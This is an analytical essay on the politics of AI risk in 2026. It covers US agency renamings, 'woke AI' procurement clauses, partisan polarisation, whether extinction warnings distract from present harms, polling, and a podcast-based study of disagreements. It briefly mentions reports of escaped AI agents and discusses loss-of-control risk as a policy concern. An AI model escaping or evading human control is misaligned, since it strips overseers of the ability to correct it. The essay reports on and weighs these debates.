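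The second renaming followed an order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Mondaq, the new term keeps the old legal definition for now, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program like the Dutch fraud score therefore counts as super intelligence in official American usage. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the word already means something else to researchers. Trump wanted a name that conveyed the technology's promise, but the change also means that anyone who proposes a ban on superintelligence, as Senator Sanders has, must now make clear that it would not cover spreadsheet software with a forecasting tool. Kratsios has to propose a new legal definition, so the official term may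 not stay this broad.

The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, which has also dropped "safety" from its name. The American centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

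CAISSI is still publishing. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", roughly how much AI adds to what people can do. The guidance is useful to evaluators, but the public can't learn from it how a given model performed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the reports of escaped agents changed the administration's tone. Trump met AI executives in September, and they signed voluntary commitments. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump then put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to make recommendations. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated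 Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, to be handled in secret, and that this overshadowed privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Others thought CAISSI might gain money and prominence by moving closer to the president.

### Whose views a chatbot should reflect

In July 2025 Trump also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke" is an American label, now mostly hostile, for progressive views on matters such as race and gender. The order applies only to large language models that the government buys. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the order's two principles. A "truth-seeking" model puts factual accuracy first and acknowledges uncertainty, and an "ideologically neutral" one does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological positions.

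People who study algorithmic harm should recognise the complaint about political bias. If millions of people ask chatbots about abortion or immigration and hear mostly one side, the people on the other side have suffered something close to what Shelby and colleagues call a representational harm. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) describes evidence of one-sided answers from a Washington Post analysis of chatbots' responses on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave the right-leaning view alone.

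Such a lopsided result is unlikely to be an accident. How much of it is bias depends on the questions, since there are several reasonable views on whether taxes should rise but only one on whether the climate is warming. The score also depends heavily on who picks the 29 issues and labels the arguments. The two principles can conflict, because on some factual questions the truth favours one party. Neutrality also needs a baseline, since a moderate answer in Texas may sound right-wing in Denmark.

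Vendors attacked the draft contract terms as unworkable. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then removed most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" from its final clause. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. It still lets the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that phrase could mean very different things to different people, and worried that officials might call content ideological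 as an excuse to drop a supplier.

The Pentagon, by contrast, has issued guidance for enforcing the two principles, as Harper (2026) reported in October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Under the Pentagon's model terms, a contractor has 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* adds that the budget office wants agencies to be able to end contracts with vendors who refuse to correct violations.

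McSherry's worry has some precedent. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company because it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. The dispute was about military uses, not how Claude answers questions about immigration. The Pentagon then listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, using "risk" to describe a supplier that had rejected its customer's terms. Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a security threat, but in October Anthropic was still asking an appeals court to rehear its challenge to the listing.

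### AI on Fox News

*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) analyses Fox News coverage of AI risk since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Hansen finds that the network presents the risk mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals must deal with themselves. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism that attempts to "reconstruct capitalism" and narrows the range of government responses that seem legitimate.

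The first part of this claim is about content, so other researchers can check it against the coverage. It also fits earlier evidence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted outlets in six countries by political leaning and found that right-leaning ones warned of governments using AI to push a leftist agenda and of chatbots recommending left-leaning newspapers. So conservative outlets do report AI risks, but they select different ones.

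Media coverage alone cannot support the claim about capitalism. Fox may present China as a threat because its editors believe it is one, because viewers like such coverage, or because China is in fact a threat, and the broadcasts would look much the same in each case. Hansen openly writes from a normative position and proposes an alternative way of talking about AI, centred on "human flourishing". Trump's order of January 2025 also gives "human flourishing" as a purpose of American dominance, so the phrase alone does not distinguish the two programmes.

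### How a shared worry became a party issue

American politicians used to be less divided over AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. About 65 per cent of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2 per cent of those emailed, and they may have cared more about AI than their colleagues did. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

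Jacobson and colleagues then traced the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split:

1. how people define the problem
2. which policy tools they propose
3. who takes part
4. which existing area of policy the issue gets attached to

A bill in Idaho is an example of the first trigger. Its Republican sponsor wanted to regulate programs that score defendants before trial, and supporters began by warning of racial bias. A defence lawyers' representative answered that bias in the existing bail system was real, while bias in the algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem". Critics of the existential-risk framing draw the same contrast between real and theoretical harms. The sponsor then argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The bill passed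 unanimously. It also had the support of the powerful bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release defendants without bail.

In Illinois, legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against a bill that used a different policy tool, requiring some employers to report applicants' race. The survey also showed a partisan divide over policy tools, with 67 per cent of Democrats preferring formal regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

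In 2021, Colorado's legislators split on party lines over a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations had taken one side and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups the other. The next year, some Republicans backed limits on facial recognition. Six academics supported that bill, and it covered schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming only about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates attach a new issue to the policy area that gives them the best chance. The two bills differed in subject, witnesses and tools, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. The cases also include only bills that passed, and the triggers may have worked differently on bills that failed.

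Calling a fault "woke" ties AI to an existing dispute between the parties, much as talk of racial bias did in Colorado. That may please a party's supporters, but it may not lead them to take political action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most knew little about AI and automation, but they were widely pessimistic about jobs and wanted governments to act. The experiment showed them competing political narratives about the economic effects and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action. Support for the more extreme petitions also fell.

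Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain why politicians hesitate to make AI a bigger issue. Their narratives concerned jobs and automation, so people may react differently to extinction or biased chatbots, and signing a petition takes much less commitment than striking or voting. The researchers also posted their results in March 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the finding holds, a politician who turns AI into a party fight can persuade people about what the government should do but leave fewer of them willing to push for it.

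## Whether warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms

Many critics of the existential-risk framing think that warnings of extinction use up voters' limited attention, which people already being harmed by AI need. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said that talk of existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". It also cites Nick Clegg, who wanted full attention on current problems when he was Meta's president of global affairs, so the complaint does not come only from people who distrust AI companies.

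This is the distraction claim: attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. It combines at least four claims that need different evidence:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. News organisations that cover extinction cover present harms less.
3. Money for research on extinction leaves less money for research on present harms.
4. Lawmakers who respond to warnings of extinction pass fewer or weaker laws about present harms.

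Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a voter may worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while her senator spends the year on superintelligence. Each claim also compares the world with one in which nobody issued the warnings. Evidence that concern about present harms has grown therefore doesn't refute them, because concern might have grown faster without the warnings.

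### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make individuals worry less about present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

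In each study, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause each outcome, but the wording mixed up whether AI could cause it with whether it would. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

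Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the warnings also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how these ratings changed.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
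| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the P-values upwards. After that adjustment, only the top row passes, and it shows people becoming *more* worried about immediate harms.

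The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the only result that favours the distraction claim. It narrowly misses the threshold, and Study 3 did not reproduce it with 60 per cent more people. Study 3 does not settle the matter, though, because it had no British participants and so could not have detected an effect confined to Britain. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them, which may have changed how they judged each one.

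Study 3 makes a large effect unlikely, at least among Americans. Its result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, as calculated from the unadjusted P-value of 0.45. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

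The experiments also leave out much of what critics have in mind. Participants read a few headlines once, while the public has heard about extinction for years. They reported their own views, and they came from an online panel that Hoes and Gilardi balanced for gender and ideology but that was not necessarily representative. Most importantly, a participant could rate both extinction and job losses eight out of ten, whereas limited attention forces people to choose between concerns.

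Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. It is hard to believe that they pictured everyone dying and judged it no worse than biased software. Perhaps they did not take the question literally, or had already discounted the impact because extinction seemed improbable.

### Campaigners who want to change the subject

A survey from the following year, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), did make people choose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who conducted it, believe that AI could cause human extinction and want laws to prevent it, but they think that warnings about it have failed to create public pressure. Their organisations include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to learn which messages a campaign should use, so their study is closer to market research than to a neutral test of public opinion.

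An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

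Each theme had only three messages, so the results depend heavily on their wording. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and better sentences about extinction might have scored higher. Choosing a message as compelling is also much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

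Still, the results make it hard to believe that talk of extinction makes most people forget about jobs, since concern about jobs wins when the two compete directly. They also give people who fear extinction a reason to talk less about it. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that reduce AI risks generally. That may not work, because a law that keeps teenagers away from romantic chatbots would protect children but do almost nothing about superintelligence.

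### Space in the news

Existential risk appeared in 6.7 per cent of North American coverage of AI risks and 9.0 per cent of European coverage, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Societal risks appeared in about half of the coverage in both regions. If every North American article that mentioned extinction had replaced one about a present harm, the replacements would have made up about one in fifteen of the region's articles on AI risks.

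*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* finds a similar pattern in 12,385 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study put extinction in the same category as ordinary technical failures, and even this broad category's highest share was only 21.4 per cent of articles, in Israel. The share for socioeconomic and environmental harms ranged from 25.1 per cent in Israel to 44.6 per cent in South Africa.

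These shares limit how much displacement there could have been, but they don't rule it out. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a short item on page 12, and an average over nearly three years doesn't show what happened in the weeks after the pause letter. Both sets of articles also predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines.

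Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches after that spring's warnings. Searches for several critics of AI companies held steady or rose. A statistical model linked more searches about existential risk to fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model allowed for general interest in AI but assumed that no other hidden influence affected both kinds of search. That assumption is unlikely to hold, so the model is weak evidence either way.

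### Two sets of donors

The same analysis examined grants. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Its new grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was also larger than the previous one. Both are among the best-known organisations researching present harms, and these grants give no sign that donors were abandoning that work.

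More recent figures show funding growing on both sides. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, counts half a billion dollars from ten foundations for responsible AI, though the article comes from a grant-finding service with an interest in making the field look well funded. On the safety side, the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Another funder, Macroscopic, plans to give $100 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 per cent of the roughly $34 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, or about $29 million, went to AI.

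We cannot simply compare the two totals, because they overlap. Almeida mentions $40 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety.

Whether funding for one side reduced funding for the other depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exists to help humanity survive, so if it didn't fund work on AI, it would probably have spent more on preventing pandemics than on auditing benefits software. Diversion is more plausible for government research budgets, where one agency may have to choose between research on extinction and research on present harms, and for researchers. A graduate student who takes a well-paid fellowship on loss of control can't spend the same years studying discrimination, and foundations' spending totals don't measure that shift.

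### An industry strategy?

The distraction claim matters most for lawmaking, because a distracted legislature can leave people unprotected even if everyone else is paying attention. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the question as open because Hoes and Gilardi's results concern individuals, not institutions.

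Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, accuses AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* of deliberately using warnings of extinction to draw concern away from present harms. In 1953, American cigarette executives facing evidence that smoking was dangerous agreed to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a better strategy by exaggerating a future danger so that present ones looked small. Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed kept to it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

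The timing is suggestive, but von der Leyen may have weakened the Act for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete. Kayser-Bril also offers no evidence of what the executives intended, and credits the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Center for AI Safety published it and many academics signed it.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument behind such accusations in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

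- it increases hype and investment
- technology executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians concentrate on laws about future AI

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

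Those who doubt that extinction warnings distract from present harms accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were influential long before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and those in the tobacco and energy industries typically played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

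Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and rules written for one danger may reduce another. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this is pointless.

They are right that critics have rarely shown causation, but they make the critics' argument easier to defeat by giving it so many parts. A critic could give up the points about investment and executives, keep only the one about politicians, and still have a serious complaint. Their evidence on politicians is also thin, consisting mainly of Newsom's decisions and President Biden's 2023 order, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's writers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter,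 although that does not affect the paper's logic.

### What American officials have written about

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents about AI, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had classified which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it described specific measures in any detail.

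| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Officials mentioned discrimination more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, so they had not forgotten it. They rarely mentioned jobs or the environment, but they hardly mentioned loss of control either, so concern about it is unlikely to explain the neglect. Hung and colleagues suggest that distributive questions are neglected because people struggle to agree on them. The comparison would look less one-sided if it included the 123 documents on dangerous capabilities, some of which concern catastrophes. It also leaves out general laws against discrimination, which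 apply whether or not a program is involved. Totals for the whole six years can't show whether attention shifted after 2023.

Later events are harder to dismiss. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all favoured pacing AI development by September 2026, so companies clearly do now talk about future dangers. The voluntary commitments and the Super Intelligence Force that followed, which Amos Toh thinks overshadowed civil rights, are very close to what Kayser-Bril describes.

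But the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, long before those warnings, and it did so in the name of American dominance. Talk of rivalry therefore seems to have weakened federal protections against present harms more than talk of extinction has. If executives hoped to keep regulators away by frightening people, that was also risky, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, because frightened voters may demand regulation. In the September poll that The Blaze reported, 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

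### What people fear in 2026

Jobs are the top worry about AI in many surveys. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in late 2025, 64 per cent worried about job losses, 56 per cent about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52 per cent about misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

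How the public ranks its concerns about AI depends on which ones pollsters include. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study of 16 concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation. Experts have different concerns, and in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks.

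Chapman University's annual survey of American fears also covers dangers unrelated to AI. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) reports that 51.9 per cent feared AI harming the political process, which put it third, and 49.7 per cent feared AI hurting the economy. Corrupt officials came first, at 61.1 per cent. Chapman had not asked about AI before, so the "first time" in the headline is less significant than it sounds. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people who used AI a lot worried about it less.

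Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* shows that worry about jobs crosses party lines. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. Opinions differ more between countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists job losses, loss of human control and misuse among the most common fears in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, while Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

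Extinction looks like a much bigger worry when pollsters ask about it directly. Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico in mid-September 2026, while the warnings from Anthropic's staff were in the news. The Blaze reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, an answer equally common among Trump and Harris voters. Another 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with the 27 per cent who named rogue AI as a fear in the YouGov survey. Some people may have changed their minds between the two surveys, but many could think that AI might well destroy humanity and still worry more about their jobs.

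A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI harming people on its own, and an even larger share worried about people using AI to harm others. Concern about jobs also remained widespread, after weeks in which Americans had heard more about extinction than at any time since 2023.

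## Whether the sides differ in values or in predictions

In the September 2026 poll for Politico, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. This counts against the view that ideology divides the sides in the AI risk debate, because people's fears should then follow their politics. The sides may want much the same things but make different predictions. If so, evidence could eventually settle their dispute, without the bargaining or voting needed when people want different things.

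### Choosing what to fear

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case that values come first in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that because nobody can worry about every danger, people pick the ones that justify the way of life they already favour. People who value hierarchy worry about war and disorder, which are reasons to obey the authorities. People who value free markets worry about economic decline and see new technology mostly as an opportunity. Members of small, egalitarian campaign groups worry about pollution and other hidden damage, for which they can blame big companies and governments. Douglas and Wildavsky accepted that the dangers were real, but thought Americans had become so alarmed about pollution in particular partly because more of them had joined such groups.

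The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later used surveys to test a version of this idea, which they called cultural cognition. They scored people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian, and compared the scores with what people believed about particular risks. In a study of about 1,500 Americans published in 2012, the people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided about climate change. They should have agreed the most if the disagreement came from not understanding the science. Kahan argued that an ordinary person gains little from being right about the climate and a lot from agreeing with friends, and that people who reason well are also good at defending what their friends think.

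The sides in the AI debate can be roughly sorted by their values. DAIR blames big companies, Andreessen trusts markets, and the signatories of the pause letter want independent experts to check what the labs do. These categories may overlap, since the signatories also complain about unelected tech leaders and would fit among the egalitarians too. A better test is whether people's views on AI match their views on unrelated subjects. If you can guess what someone thinks about the risk of extinction from AI from what they think about gun laws, their values probably partly shape their view of AI.

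The evidence is mixed. The Politico poll suggests that party loyalty doesn't predict fear of extinction, and in the 2021 survey of state legislators, Democrats and Republicans worried about AI almost equally but disagreed about how to regulate it. But Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes an American left that has largely settled on one view of what AI can do. It quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic* and other left-wing publications making much the same claim, that language models merely predict the next word. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program". Left-wing politics doesn't require any particular view of how capable AI will become, so if many people on the left share one, they probably got it from each other. These are selected quotations, though, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, is an exception.

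### Taking arguments apart

The rival view is that the sides mostly share values and disagree about what AI will do. Two officials might have to choose between Policy A, which repairs a benefits system, and Policy B, which lowers the risk of extinction. Even if they weigh people and losses identically, they can rank the policies in opposite orders if one expects B to lower the risk by ten times as much as the other does. An observer who saw only their votes might conclude that only one of them cared about poor families.

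In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast to find the source of such disagreements. The interviews typically last two to three hours, and the guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The paper treats an opinion as a conclusion that rests on a chain of premises and sorts the premises into five types. The examples in the table come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; the AI researcher Yann LeCun; the investor Ray Dalio; the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman; and Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots.

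| Type of premise | What it claims | Example | Share left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Every technological revolution eliminates some jobs and creates others (Altman) | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 4.9% |
| Causal | One thing brings about another | Automation produces gaps in wealth (Dalio) | 32.3% |
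| Definitional | What counts as something | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood (Kuyda) | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable (Huberman) | 42.5% |

The researchers used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. Two language models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked both summaries against the transcript and wrote a final one. The same three models then extracted each guest's conclusions and premises and identified how they were connected. Speakers rarely spell out every step, so the models also added the unstated premises that an argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, which the models labelled by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic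 or neutral.

Koçak and colleagues then took three topics (extinction, jobs and human relationships) and paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two had never met. For each pair, they used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, to find premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions only follow from others, so they also used the models to check whether each one would disappear if the speakers settled another. If it would not, they counted it as a root disagreement.

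LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they make different predictions about AI. LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between them. Four follow from a fifth, over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two root disagreements are over whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

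The next table shows each type's share of root disagreements. The figures in brackets are each type's share of all premises in the paired arguments, which is the share of disagreements it would have if people were equally likely to disagree about any premise.

| Type | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
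| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

About two-thirds of the roots of disagreement over extinction concern causes and forecasts, and about a ninth concern values. On jobs, the largest share concerns what will happen, especially whether new work will replace the old as it has in the past.

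Values and definitions weigh more in the debate about relationships. Kuyda argues that chatbots make people less lonely, and cites her company's figure that 80 per cent of conversations make users feel better. Huberman doesn't dispute the figure. He thinks real human contact is better, so for him the figure doesn't settle whether a chatbot should replace it. But there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this topic. Values and definitions carried more weight in them than you would expect from how often speakers raised them, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

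### What the podcast can't show

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They found nothing invented. However, they compared the arguments with the models' summaries rather than the recordings, and they did not check how the models had sorted the disagreements.

The models' sorting is sometimes odd. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI systems built to win people's intimacy to weapons of mass destruction. The models coded this as a factual premise, although few people would call something a weapon of mass destruction without also condemning it. They traced Marc Andreessen's dispute with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky to one factual and one causal root, but the factual one is about whether warnings of extinction are testable. That is partly a dispute about what should count as evidence, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge their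 five types don't capture separately.

The unstated values are a bigger problem. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises implicit. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered these premises, so silence didn't automatically count as agreement. But a model filling a gap will tend to supply something bland. For Dalio, it supplied the premise that inequality of education is a serious harm, which Altman could accept without changing his mind. People who agree on what is good and bad can still disagree about how to trade those things off. The seriously ill patient and the longtermist both think extinction is bad, as LeCun and Yampolskiy do, but they could disagree about MIRI's ban even if they agreed on every forecast.

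The study also compares optimists with pessimists, but the present-harm framing fits neither group. Four guests argued that catastrophe is speculative or far away and that the real risk is AI amplifying bias, fraud and inequality. Because they dismissed the risk of extinction, their arguments appear on the optimistic side of that debate. Bias and discrimination received only 50 of the 3,215 topic labels, and Koçak and colleagues did not analyse disagreements about them. Concentration of power, one of DAIR's main complaints, received 138 labels but was not among the three topics they analysed either.

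A better choice of topics would not have solved this, because the method sets aside differences of emphasis. One person can consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and that it is already ruining people's lives. DAIR and the Center for AI Safety disagree about which danger governments should deal with first, but the method tests whether one person could hold both conclusions, and conclusions about different dangers would usually pass. The researchers' example of a pair with no contradictory premises includes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said that talk of controlling superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. His argument was about which problems deserve attention, so in the sum that ranks policies A and B, it concerns the weights as much as the probabilities.

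Researchers could test whether the sides differ in values or in predictions by asking each to assume the other's forecast. Someone who works on discrimination could say what she would want governments to do if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, and someone who fears extinction could say what he would want if the chance were one in a billion. If their answers were similar, they would differ mainly in their predictions.

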